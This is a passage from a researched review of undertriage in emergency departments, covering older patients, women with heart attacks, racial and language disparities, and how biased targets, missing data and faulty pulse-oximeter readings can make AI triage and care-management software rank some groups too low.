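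Erwander's (2025) doctoral thesis at Lund University in Sweden, *Evaluation of factors influencing mortality and hospitalization among geriatric patients*, recorded the triage levels of 483 patients aged 65 or over who died within seven days of a visit. Of these patients, 22% had been triaged as yellow, the middle colour on the Swedish scale, or as a less urgent colour. The thesis had no younger group for comparison.

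The table gives miss rates calculated from the counts in these studies. A miss is a rank at the third level or lower.

| Study | Outcome that counts as urgent | Miss rate, older | Miss rate, younger | Missed per 100 visits, older | Missed per 100 visits, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platts-Mills and colleagues | Immediate life-saving intervention | 23% (6 of 26) | no data | 0.8 | no data |
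| Kemp and colleagues | Intensive or high-dependency care | 27% (27 of 101) | 38% (34 of 89) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Chung and colleagues | Intensive care | 50% (2,266 of 4,539) | 50% (1,512 of 3,030) | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| Nguyen (80 and over) | Death or early intensive care | 11% (705 of 6,338) | 14% (1,565 of 11,209) | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Erwander | Death within seven days | 22% (108 of 483) | no data | 0.4 | no data |

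Much of the variation between hospitals comes from how readily nurses use the top two levels. Nurses in Boston gave level 1 or 2 to 56% of patients over 80, while nurses in the Korean and Finnish hospitals gave those levels to 14% and 12% of patients aged 65 or over.

Serious illness is more common in old age, so nurses in Boston and Korea missed more cases per 100 visits among older patients, even though their miss rates for these patients were equal or lower. The same triage level therefore carries more risk for an older patient. In Boston, about 3.3% of over-80s at level 3 had a critical outcome, compared with 0.9% of younger adults. A department that has everyone at level 3 wait equally long accepts over three times more risk for its oldest patients than for younger adults.

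Three weaknesses could hide a higher miss rate in older people. First, the comparisons mainly use intensive care as the outcome, which leaves out patients too frail for it. Second, each study covers only one or two hospitals (the thesis covers two in one Swedish region), so local habits strongly affect the results. Third, researchers had to drop patients with no recorded triage level, who are often very ill. In Boston, these visits accounted for about 10% of critical outcomes in over-80s and 15% in younger adults. Nguyen calculated that the gap in AUROC could vanish or reverse under extreme assumptions about these visits, though it barely changed when they were all counted as level 1.

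### Rules that nurses did not apply

Undertriage can happen because a nurse departs from the scale's rules or because the rules don't suit older patients' physiology, and the two causes need different remedies. Re-triage by experts mostly detects departures from the rules, because the experts apply the same scale to the same notes. When Platts-Mills and colleagues had an expert nurse re-triage a sample of 50 cases, the expert disagreed with the original level in 17, of which 13 had been undertriaged.

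The Basel team classified its 117 cases by where in the ESI the nurse went wrong. In 36 cases the nurse overlooked a high-risk situation, sometimes along with another error, and in 28 the vital signs were outside the limits at point D. In another 25, the only error was misjudging how many resources the patient would need.

In March 2010 the hospital tried to fix the problem by requiring every triage nurse to attend an hour's teaching on these pitfalls, with real cases of undertriage. A year later, Grossmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues repeated the expert review on 394 older patients (*Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients*, 2014). The experts, who did not know the level the nurse had assigned or the patient's outcome, judged that nurses had undertriaged 24.1% of patients, compared with 22.5% before. Nurses assigned levels 1 and 2 to 33% of patients, up from 20%, but the experts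 would also have used these levels more often than before.

Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the errors. The ten nurses who took a test before and after the session scored 4.9 and then 5.3 out of 6, so they already knew most of the answers. But nurses often didn't record every vital sign. Only 28 of the 176 patients they put at level 3 in the follow-up had a full set, and breathing rate was missing most often. Staff have to count it by eye for a minute, while machines measure the rest. The odds of a correct level were 4.5 times as high when the nurse had recorded breathing rate, though this may be partly because careful nurses both count breaths and triage well.

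Grossmann and colleagues also suspected that some nurses knowingly avoid level 2 in a crowded department, but did not test this.

### Signs that age mutes

The ESI uses the same vital-sign limits for an adult of 25 and an adult of 85. Several changes in older people can keep a seriously ill patient within those limits:

- Fever is weaker. Many older people have a lower normal temperature and a smaller rise during infection, so a reading that looks unremarkable may be a fever for that patient.
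- The heart may not speed up. Beta blockers, common drugs for high blood pressure and heart disease, slow the pulse and blunt its response to infection or inflammation.
- Blood pressure can fall a long way and still look normal. Someone whose usual reading is 170 may be in serious trouble at 110, which no triage scale flags without knowing the usual figure.
- Breathing may not quicken as much when oxygen runs low, because the body's response weakens with age.
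- Confusion may be the main sign of an infection, but a nurse who has never met a patient with dementia cannot easily tell whether it is new.

Existing illnesses also complicate triage. A patient with chronic lung disease may always have a low oxygen reading, so a nurse can mistake an acute fall for the patient's normal state, or the reverse.

Erwander measured how well single vital signs predicted death within seven days among 25,450 older patients. Blood pressure was the best predictor, with an AUROC of 0.70, and temperature was no better than chance (0.49). Reduced consciousness was among the strongest warning signs in a statistical model that combined several measurements, but staff had not recorded the level of consciousness for 29% of patients. In Kraków, however, the older patients with serious head and neck injuries whom triage had missed typically had normal consciousness (*Undertriage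 of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department*).

*Delayed Evaluation of Abdominal Pain in an Elderly Patient* (Klimkiv, Utter and Barnes, 2023), published by the US patient-safety agency, describes a case that combined muted signs with a missed rule. A woman of 85 arrived at a crowded emergency department at 6 pm with stomach pain that had begun that morning. A triage nurse first saw her at 8 pm. The woman rated her pain 7 out of 10, and she did not tense her stomach muscles when the nurse examined her. Her temperature was 35.8°C, her blood pressure was 110/73 and her heart rate was 104. The nurse assigned level 3 and sent her back to the waiting room. A scan at about 9.30 pm showed that much of her bowel had died, but the emergency doctor did not learn of the result until 10.35 pm. A surgeon judged that she could not be saved, and she died about two hours later.

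Age can hide the signs a nurse would look for in such a patient. Thinner stomach muscles tense less visibly, and nerve changes dull pain and make it harder to locate. But her heart rate was above the ESI's limit of 100, and Klimkiv and colleagues concluded that she should have had level 2. If a beta blocker had kept her pulse at 84, the nurse could have followed point D exactly and still left her at level 3. The wrong level did not cause the two-hour wait before triage, and the commentary leaves open whether faster care would have saved her.

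No study described here shows how much undertriage each cause accounts for. To find out, experts would have to re-triage the patients who turned out to be seriously ill. Nguyen had enough such patients but no access to their charts.

### Patients without a specific complaint

Some patients, most of them old, report only that they feel weak, exhausted or generally unwell. Doctors call these non-specific complaints, which researchers in Basel defined as complaints that match no list of specific symptoms and suggest no initial diagnosis. The same group's *Emergency Presentations With Nonspecific Complaints* (Karakoumis, Nickel and colleagues, 2015) reports that up to 20% of older emergency patients have such complaints. Between 51% and 59% of people with them turn out to have an acute illness.

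Kemp, Mertanen and colleagues (2020), in *Nonspecific complaints in the emergency department*, pooled the studies that compared patients with non-specific complaints to other patients. Those with non-specific complaints had 2.5 times the odds of dying in hospital but about half the odds of getting an urgent rank. This looks like undertriage of a whole group, but the pooled figures do not adjust for age. In one of the studies, the median age was 82 for patients with non-specific complaints and 66 for all patients. Admission to intensive care was also about equally common in both groups, so the higher mortality does not show that patients with non-specific complaints needed treatment within minutes.

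Comparing only older patients reduces confounding by age. Among 4,927 Swedish patients aged 65 or over, Erwander found that 9% of those with non-specific complaints, such as weakness, died within 30 days. This was close to the 10% for breathlessness and higher than the 5% for stomach pain and 2% for chest pain. Erwander writes in the thesis's discussion that non-specific complaints had the highest mortality of the four, but the results show slightly higher mortality for breathlessness.

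Studies of individual diseases give clearer evidence that care for these patients is delayed. The review by Kemp and colleagues cites a study in which doctors missed 15% of strokes overall but 64% of strokes in patients with a non-specific complaint. In another study, patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, waited significantly longer for antibiotics if their complaint was non-specific.

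Patients with non-specific complaints are hard to count because the label depends partly on the staff who assign it. Staff seem to use it for more patients when a department is busy, perhaps because nobody has time to draw out a clearer account. In the first Basel sample, a quarter of the undertriaged patients had non-specific complaints, according to *Undertriaged Elders Might Appear Ignored in Chart*, but the follow-up sample showed no clear link between such complaints and undertriage.

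### Heart attacks without chest pain

Chest pain is the most common symptom of a heart attack, and many hospitals use it to decide who gets an immediate heart tracing. Estimates of how many heart attack patients have no chest pain differ almost tenfold. In *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction*, de Barros e Silva, Soeiro and colleagues (2026) found that 4.8% of 3,501 Brazilian patients had neither chest pain nor pain in the upper stomach. They compare this with an earlier American registry, in which 43.6% had no chest pain. The gap is probably due mainly to how chest pain was defined, since another 29% of the Brazilian patients had chest pain that doctors considered atypical. *Gender Differences among Elderly Patients with Primary Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* reports that 12% of men and 22% of women had no chest pain in a sample of older patients with major heart attacks.

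The share of patients with neither kind of pain also varied with who recorded the symptoms. It was 3.2% when emergency doctors in the Brazilian hospitals recorded them and 11.0% when cardiologists did so by video or telephone link. The cardiologists may have asked better questions, but they also saw different patients in a later period.

Patients without pain died more often. Among patients whom emergency doctors assessed, in-hospital mortality was 9.0% without chest or upper-stomach pain and 1.3% with typical chest pain. For the most time-critical type of heart attack, mortality without pain was 29.4%, but this was only five deaths among 17 patients. De Barros e Silva and colleagues did not adjust these figures for age or other illnesses and did not report triage levels, so the figures show that patients without pain are at risk but not how often triage missed them. In a Korean registry,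 patients with atypical chest pain reached hospital later, got treatment later and died more often (*Clinical Impact of Atypical Chest Pain and Diabetes Mellitus*). None of these samples includes heart attacks that nobody recognised.

The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* discourages the word "atypical", partly because the label may contribute to late diagnosis. An audit that searches records for the word would miss patients whose doctors have stopped using it.

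### Newer versions of the scales

Little evidence suggests that revisions to the ESI have solved the problem. The adult limits at point D are the same in the current handbook as in the version the Basel nurses used in 2009. In Boston, the ESI's AUROC for younger adults rose from 0.795 to 0.834 over the years studied, but for the over-80s it stayed between 0.744 and 0.755. Those data end in 2019, before the current edition, and none of the studies above tested that edition in older patients.

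In 2017, Canada published guidance on applying its triage scale to older people, covering atypical presentation, confusion and the effects of taking multiple drugs. Chung and colleagues suggest that this approach may explain why, in a study of the Canadian scale, only 2% of older patients with an immediate threat to life got level 3. That study appeared in 2011, before the guidance, so its result is not evidence that the guidance worked. Researchers in Finland adjusted two triage methods for age, and Nguyen reports that this improved prediction of some outcomes but not others.

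A simpler proposal is to move every older patient up a level. Robert Suter, a professor of emergency medicine in Dallas, recommended this in 2013 for patients above 65 or 70. By the Boston counts, moving all the over-80s at level 3 to level 2 would have meant moving 21,194 patients to catch about 700 who were critically ill, or one in 30. Almost 99% of the over-80s would then have been at level 1 or 2, and all of them would have faced a longer urgent queue, including those nurses had already ranked correctly.

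## Are women and minority patients undertriaged?

Nurses have undertriaged women with heart attacks more often than men with heart attacks. Across all visits, the evidence on women is mixed, and the largest study suggests that they are undertriaged less often than men. Several American studies have found that nurses give Black and Hispanic patients less urgent levels than white patients with the same complaint. Most of these studies did not check how ill the patients turned out to be, so they can't show by themselves that the less urgent levels were wrong.

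### Women with heart attacks

Heart attacks are a useful test case because blood tests and heart tracings later confirm the diagnosis. *Effect of patient sex on triage for ischaemic heart disease* (Kuhn, Page and colleagues, 2014) used Australian emergency department records from 2005 to 2010. Nurses triaged 61% of men with heart attacks correctly, but only 51.4% of women. If all the incorrect ranks were too low, which is likely because heart attacks belong near the top of the scale, nurses undertriaged 39% of the men and 49% of the women.

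Men also got treatment sooner on average. Time to treatment did not differ between men and women whom nurses had triaged correctly, but women waited longer among those triaged incorrectly. This suggests that correct triage would remove much of women's delay, though correctly triaged patients may also have had clearer symptoms, which would speed up every later step.

*Temporal changes in emergency department triage of patients with acute myocardial infarction* (Atzema, Schull and colleagues, 2011) found that 33.3% of 6,605 heart attack patients in Ontario were triaged at level 3 or a less urgent level in 2004/2005, down from 50.3% about four years earlier. Being triaged this low was associated with waiting 12 minutes longer for a heart tracing and 21 minutes longer for clot-dissolving drugs. In patients with the most time-critical type of heart attack, it was also associated with 50% higher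 odds of dying within 90 days. Triage improved least for older patients, people with diabetes and patients at hospitals that saw few heart attacks.

An earlier paper by Atzema's group found that women, older people and people with diabetes were the heart attack patients most likely to be given a low priority. A trade article about it, *Which acute MI patients are most at risk for mistriage?* (2011), does not give the size of the difference between women and men, but describes a woman whose only complaint was back pain. Staff discovered her major heart attack only because they did a routine heart tracing before admitting her.

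Her case illustrates one likely cause, which is that women with heart attacks lack chest pain more often than men do. *Beyond chest pain* (Bunney, Sundaram and colleagues, 2023) reports the same of non-white patients. A nurse who treats chest pain identically in both sexes will still miss more women. Nurses' expectations may add to the problem. The trade article *Atypical MI symptoms in women mean delays* describes triage nurses who first suspected gallbladder trouble or anxiety in women and heart trouble in men.

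These studies include only heart attacks that doctors eventually diagnosed. Atzema told the trade press that doctors miss 2% to 5% of heart attacks and send the patients home, even after a full examination. If women are overrepresented among those patients, the true gap is wider than the measured one.

### Women across all visits

*Patient sex, racial and ethnic disparities in emergency department triage* (Patel, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared the ESI levels of men and women in 186,840 adult visits to three departments in the southeastern United States. The study adjusted for patients' age, type of complaint, other illnesses, insurance and how they arrived, as well as how long patients were waiting at the time. White women were less likely than white men to get level 1 or 2, but about as likely to get level 4 or 5. Hispanic and non-white women were generally the least likely to get level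 1 or 2. The differences did not vary significantly with waiting times, which is some evidence against crowding as the cause.

Patel and colleagues measured which triage level patients received, but had no reference standard for which level they needed. They also didn't adjust for vital signs. Women may have been less ill on average than men with the same type of complaint, in which case some or all of the difference in triage levels would be correct.

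Sax and colleagues compared ranks with what happened afterwards and found a lower adjusted risk of undertriage in women. But a standard that counts tests and treatments can hide undertriage in a group that gets fewer of them, as women may. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a paper on gender bias in language models used for triage, cites a registry of 598,911 heart attack admissions in which women received less intensive investigation and treatment than men of the same race.

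Hindiyeh, Kurd and colleagues (2026), in *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department*, measured how long patients waited for triage rather than the triage level they were assigned. Across 30,447 adult visits to a Jerusalem hospital, men waited an average of 10.3 minutes after arrival to see the triage nurse and women waited 10.9. They report that 76.9% of men and 75.2% of women saw the nurse within 15 minutes, but the counts printed beside those percentages give 74.7% and 73.7%. Almost all patients of both sexes saw the nurse within an hour.

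Hindiyeh and colleagues concluded that the difference has no clinical importance, and that triage at the hospital works similarly for men and women. Their data support the first conclusion but not the second, because they measured waiting time only until the nurse first met the patient, which is before the nurse assigns a level. A department could see every patient within ten minutes and still rank half of its women with heart attacks too low. The paper also can't show whether men and women were given similar levels, because its figures conflict. The results section puts 5.6% of women and 10.1% of men at levels 4 and 5, while the discussion gives 92.7% and 89.5%. The paper has no data on complaints or on what happened to the patients later.

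Women with heart attacks can be undertriaged even when women overall are not. The invented example below uses 1,000 women and 1,000 men who all need urgent care.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 50 | 100 |
| Heart attacks ranked low | 25 (50%) | 40 (40%) |
| Other urgent illness | 950 | 900 |
| Other urgent illness ranked low | 190 (20%) | 180 (20%) |
| All urgent patients ranked low | 215 (21.5%) | 220 (22.0%) |

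In this example, nurses miss a larger share of heart attacks in women than in men, and an equal share of other illnesses. Women still have the lower overall miss rate, because heart attacks are harder to recognise than the other illnesses and men have twice as many of them. An audit that pooled all urgent patients would therefore find nothing wrong. Yet five of the 25 missed women would have received an urgent rank if nurses had missed heart attacks in women at the same rate as in men.

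### Race and language in adults

*Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) examined 249,829 visits to seven hospitals in the northeastern United States by patients with chest pain, shortness of breath, stomach pain, a fall, or nausea and vomiting. The table gives some of the results, with percentages calculated from the study's counts. A higher average level means a less urgent rank.

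| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 56 | 41 | 35 |
| Given level 1 or 2 | 27.6% | 23.3% | 18.7% |
| Average level, chest pain | 2.55 | 2.62 | 2.68 |
| Average level, chest pain, under age 50 | 2.66 | 2.72 | 2.76 |
| Average level, falls | 2.91 | 3.11 | 3.14 |
| Average level, falls, under age 50 | 3.18 | 3.28 | 3.29 |
| Doctor's work per visit, chest pain | 3.55 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

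A difference of 0.07 between two averages would result if nurses ranked 7 in every 100 patients one level lower. The white patients were much older, and a fall or chest pain is more dangerous at 80 than at 30. Limiting the comparison to people under 50 halves the gap for falls but barely changes the gap for chest pain between Black and white patients. Joseph and colleagues also argued that age can't explain the gaps because nurses tend to undertriage older people. That argument is weak because one of the two studies they cite for it, the Kaiser study, found a lower adjusted risk of undertriage in the oldest patients.

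The last row gives work relative value units, a billing measure of how much a doctor did for the patient. Black and Hispanic patients with chest pain had lower ranks but more intensive visits, which could mean that nurses underestimated how ill they were. Another explanation is that doctors order more tests when they know less about a patient. Patients whose main language was not English had much more intensive visits for chest pain (4.38 units, against 3.70 for English speakers), but only slightly less urgent levels (2.62 against 2.59). Joseph and colleagues suggest that nurses short of time skip the interpreter and miss details, while doctors compensate with tests. An earlier single-hospital study by the same researchers found the reverse racial pattern, with more intensive visits among white patients, so the measure is a poor guide to who was urgent.

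Other studies find larger racial gaps where nurses have more room for judgement. Coggan, Bischops and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients*, found wider disparities among children with normal vital signs. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* found racial differences in triage at one hospital for complaints that depend heavily on the patient's own account. Bias would produce this pattern, but so would real differences in illness that the record doesn't capture, because records are least informative about these patients. *Demographic Factors Associated with Triage Acuity, Admission and Length of Stay* (2025), which examined adults complaint by complaint, acknowledges that symptoms may differ between groups.

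Patients can also be delayed after receiving the correct triage level, and an audit of triage levels alone would miss these delays. A Yale study of 314,763 emergency visits found that in 28.8% of them, staff passed over the patient for someone who arrived later and was no more urgent (HealthDay, 2023). Black, Hispanic and Spanish-speaking patients were more likely to be passed over, as were those insured by Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes (Yale Daily News, *Black, Hispanic and low-income patients deprioritized in YNHH emergency room lines*).

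### Children with behavioural symptoms

*Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* covers 78,411 visits to 15 American emergency departments by children aged 5 to 17 with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts or aggression. Among the 74,564 visits with complete data, nurses overtriaged 57.1% and undertriaged 8.5%. The study's odds ratios compare the number of undertriaged visits per correctly triaged visit in two groups. The unadjusted ratios below are calculated from the study's counts.

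| Comparison | Undertriaged, share of visits | Odds ratio, unadjusted | Odds ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white children | 8.3% and 8.5% | 1.02 | 1.28 |
| Hispanic and white children | 8.1% and 8.5% | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| Spanish and English speakers | 10.4% and 8.3% | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| Boys and girls | 8.6% and 8.4% | 1.27 | 1.24 |

As with young adults in the Kaiser study, boys' higher odds come mainly from their higher rate of overtriage. For Black and Hispanic children, the difference appears only after adjustment. The researchers adjusted for age, language, time of arrival, earlier visits and hospital, among other things, and did not report which of these mattered most. The hospital is a plausible candidate. If Hispanic children mostly go to hospitals that undertriage few children of any background, they can be undertriaged more often than white children at every hospital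 and still have the same overall rate. The overall rate describes how often each group is undertriaged, but someone investigating bias at a particular hospital needs to compare groups within that hospital.

The definition of undertriage is also a problem. A child at level 2 counted as undertriaged if staff gave certain emergency drugs within an hour, and these include drugs used to restrain aggressive patients. The researchers write that staff may perceive Black children as older or more aggressive than they are. If this makes staff more likely to sedate calm Black children, the study would record some of them as undertriaged even though the mistake was sedating them. The paper doesn't report how many cases depended on these drugs.

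The definition also leaves out suicide risk, because the dataset doesn't record it. The ESI handbook recommends level 2 for children who are a danger to themselves, and nurses gave that level to 83.5% of the children. Many of the visits counted as overtriage may therefore have been triaged correctly. Another 342 children with a main diagnosis of suicide or self-injury got level 3, but the study counted them as undertriaged only if they also had something like abnormal vital signs, severe pain or emergency drugs.

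A Kaiser study of more than a million children's visits for any complaint found similar overall rates, with 7.4% of visits undertriaged and 58.5% overtriaged. The Hospitalist (2024) reported that the study, too, found differences in undertriage by sex, race and ethnicity.

### Showing nurses the same patient

Experiments avoid the problem that two groups of real patients are never equally ill. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), a conference abstract, describes one with four scripted emergency cases. The researchers filmed each case three times, with a white, a Black and a Hispanic actor, and randomly assigned each nurse one version of each case. The correct triage level came from the ESI handbook. The 191 nurses gave 721 ratings. They undertriaged 18% of white, 22% of Black and 24% of Hispanic patients.

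Those three percentages do not differ significantly (p = 0.48). After adjustment for the actor's sex and for differences between cases, nurses and hospitals, the odds of undertriage were 68% higher for Hispanic than for white patients, with a confidence interval from 0.2% to 182%. They were 53% higher for Black patients, but that confidence interval included zero. Nurses were no more likely to send one group to the waiting room than another. Only 24% of the invited nurses responded. There were also so few actors that a difference between two people's performances could be mistaken for a difference between ethnic groups. The results are consistent with a moderate bias, but the experiment is too small to establish it.

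Hindiyeh and colleagues cite research in which nurses judged a middle-aged man to need urgent triage, intensive care and a cardiac diagnosis more than a woman of the same age. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) replaces the nurse with a language model trained to imitate nurses in Bordeaux. Such experiments show whether sex changes the decision, but not whether the woman was ranked too low for her actual risk. Middle-aged men have more heart attacks than middle-aged women, so a nurse could rationally worry more about the man.

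### What to adjust for

Studies of real patients adjust for differences between groups to make them more comparable. Leaving out age makes white patients look more favoured than they are, because they are older on average. But adjusting for something the nurse recorded can hide the bias being studied, because that bias may have affected what the nurse wrote.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women arrive with the same tightness in the chest. The nurse records "chest pain" for 90 of the men and 60 of the women, and "anxiety" for the rest. Regardless of sex, 80% of the patients recorded as having chest pain get level 2, as do 10% of those recorded as anxious. As a result, 73 men and 52 women get level 2. An analysis that adjusts for the recorded complaint will find no difference, because it compares women labelled anxious with men labelled anxious, and the bias was in the nurse's choice of label. Patel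 and colleagues adjusted for complaint, so they could have missed a gap of this kind. Joseph and colleagues selected patients by complaint, so they would have excluded the mislabelled patients.

Pain scores raise the same problem. The children's study counted children with a pain score of 7 or more as undertriaged if they were assigned level 3. If nurses doubt some patients' pain and record lower scores for them, the error will affect both the adjustment and the reference standard. Joseph and colleagues cite studies in which doctors ordered fewer painkillers for Black and Hispanic patients, and *EQUITRIAGE* cites a review that raised concerns about sex differences in care for pain. This research is about treatment and care more broadly, and doesn't give the share of patients in severe pain whom triage missed.

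The right adjustment depends on the question. To test whether nurses treat equal information equally, researchers should adjust for what the nurse could see, preferably using measurements the nurse didn't have to interpret. To test whether urgent patients in each group got an urgent rank, researchers should start with the patients who proved to be urgent and not adjust for the complaint. If women with heart attacks wait longer only because fewer of them have chest pain, the first analysis will show no bias, but the second will show that women were missed. Retraining nurses to be fairer wouldn't help those women much, but they might benefit from the early heart tracing that Atzema suggests for women, older people and people with diabetes, even without chest pain.

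### Which claims hold up

Good evidence shows that women with heart attacks were undertriaged in Australia and Ontario, but the data are more than 15 years old. Ontario's overall miss rate fell by a third in about four years, so the size of today's gap between women and men is unknown. Whether triage disadvantages women more broadly depends on the measure. Women get the top triage levels less often than men, but the one large study that compared triage levels with later events found less undertriage among women.

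There is also good evidence that Black patients in American hospitals tend to get less urgent triage levels than white patients with the same complaint. The higher adjusted risk for Black patients in the Kaiser study is evidence that some of those levels were not urgent enough. The evidence on Hispanic patients conflicts. They had the largest gaps in Joseph and colleagues' hospitals, but almost the same adjusted risk as white patients in the Kaiser study of adults. In the children's study, the difference for Spanish speakers is more robust than the differences by race because it appears both before and after adjustment. An interpreter at the triage desk could also reduce it, even if no one knows how much of the racial gap is due to bias.

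## How does an AI system come to rank one group too low?

The error can enter at four points: when developers choose what the system should predict, when staff record the information it uses, when developers select the patients it learns from, and when staff act on its advice. The American College of Emergency Physicians' AI task force uses a similar division in *Understanding and Addressing Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clearest evidence from triage models concerns the first point. Most of the evidence for the other three comes from medical devices, hospital records and other medical software.

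### Copying the nurses

Developers train a model on past patients by giving it an answer for each one, called the training target, and adjusting the model until its output is close to those answers. The easiest target to use is the triage level the nurse assigned. The Korean model in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* learned from 133,198 patients to predict that level rather than what happened to the patient afterwards.

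Studies cited in *Interpretable Deep Learning System for Identifying Critical Patients* found that nurses got 56% of written test cases right in Taiwan, 59% in Brazil and 60% in Switzerland. The effect on a model depends on whether nurses' mistakes are occasional slips or habits. The invented example below has 200 urgent patients and assumes that nothing else in the record distinguishes the patients within each row.

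| Urgent patients | Nurses miss | An exact copy misses | A model that picks the nurses' most common level misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with chest pain | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 with weakness only | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 80 | 80 | 100 |

The exact copy repeats all 80 misses. Real models are closer to the last column, because they give each patient the level that similar patients usually got. Such a model corrects the nurses' occasional mistakes with chest pain, but it consistently ranks patients with weakness too low because the nurses usually did.

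The model trained on Bordeaux nurses' decisions is a small-scale example of this kind of inheritance. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* reports that the model was 1.1 percentage points more likely to give the less urgent level to the female version of a record than to the male version. The model was also given the nurse's sex. The difference appeared in records from female nurses and was close to zero in those from male nurses, which suggests that it came from the recorded decisions rather than random noise. A smaller model trained only on the hospital's own records was skewed in the same direction, though less so on one of two measures. The researchers warn that the effect is too small to matter for most individuals and does not prove undertriage.

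### Predicting cost instead of illness

Developers can avoid copying nurses' judgements by training the model on later events, such as costs, tests or admission. The model then learns who received care, which may differ from who needed it. The best-known example is American software that selects patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra nursing support and appointments to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year.

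The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their medical costs in the next. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

The score predicted cost almost equally well for both races. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty reaching care, distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Because of this gap in spending, an accurate prediction of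 cost underestimated how ill Black patients were.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Both figures are the percentage of selected patients who are Black, although the paper's abstract describes them as the percentage of Black patients who receive help. The simulation used health data from the year being predicted, which no software would have had when making its prediction, so a better model would not necessarily reach 46.5%.

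A second experiment is a fairer guide to what was achievable. The researchers trained three new models on the same data, again leaving out race. The table describes the patients each model put in its top 3%.

| Training target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs these patients accounted for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
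| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the algorithm's target to a mixture of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer began working with the researchers on a later version. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original findings come from one algorithm at one medical centre, but the manufacturer's national data showed the same pattern.

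*Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* reports that in 2020 Congress asked the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review medical algorithms based on race and ethnicity. A review limited to such algorithms would have missed the care-management software. Researchers later looked for ways to detect a bad target early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that used a sample of 1,024 patients to identify the least biased of the three targets.

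Emergency records have gaps similar to those in care management, which is a different task from triage. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) matched Black and white emergency patients by age, sex, complaint and triage level at two American teaching hospitals. At the Boston hospital, doctors admitted 37.7% of the white patients and 35.0% of the Black patients. They ordered blood cultures, which detect serious infections, for 10.3% of the white patients and 9.5% of the Black patients. The data can't show which of these decisions were right.

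Many models treat untested patients as if they did not have the disease. If true infection rates were equal, and untested patients were as likely to be infected as tested ones, the Boston records would show about 8% fewer infections in Black patients. The real shortfall is probably smaller, because doctors test the patients they think are most likely to be infected. The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Black patients were tested more often (19.3% against 17.2%) for troponin, which is a sign of heart damage. Chang and colleagues did not train a model on these data, so the effect on triage software is an inference.

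### Readings that make a sick patient look well

A beta blocker can hide a racing pulse, so a normal pulse is less reassuring in a patient who takes one. Software can learn to account for this only if its inputs also include the patient's age or drugs.

When a measurement is missing, developers often fill in a typical value, so the system may treat a patient breathing 30 times a minute as breathing 16 times. Jeremiah Hinson, who works on triage software at Johns Hopkins University, told Brooks (2024), in *Triage*, that predictions may also be less accurate for an ethnic group whose medical records have less complete lists of existing illnesses. Hinson said his team's checks had found equal accuracy across groups at its hospitals, but the article gives no figures.

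Some recorded readings are wrong. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment affects the result. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) compared readings from five fingertip models with blood samples from 903 patients in English intensive care units. At the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

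A one-point error in an oximeter reading can change a triage level. If a patient's true oxygen saturation is 91%, a correct reading is below the ESI's limit of 92%, but a reading one point too high is not. Martin and colleagues estimated how often each device showed more than 94% when the true figure was 92% or lower. Depending on the device, the rate ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. The overall error measure in the international standard for oximeters did not reveal this difference.

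The National Health Service had supplied these devices for home use, and the researchers tested them on patients on ventilators, so hospital oximeters may perform better at a triage desk. But *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* also found racial differences in accuracy in hospital databases covering 87,971 patients. Low oxygen that the oximeter had missed was associated with organ dysfunction and death. These studies establish that the readings are faulty, and it is a short inference that software relying on them would undertriage the affected patients.

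The recorded complaint can also be misleading. If a nurse without an interpreter writes "unwell" for a patient who was trying to describe pressure in the chest, the software never receives that symptom. Alamoudi and colleagues argue that software built mainly on data from majority-language speakers may rank other patients too low, and cite reviews in which symptom checkers often disagreed with clinicians about non-native speakers. They also see a possible benefit, since language software can recognise "feeling pressure in chest" as a sign of heart trouble, but it can do this only if someone records the phrase.

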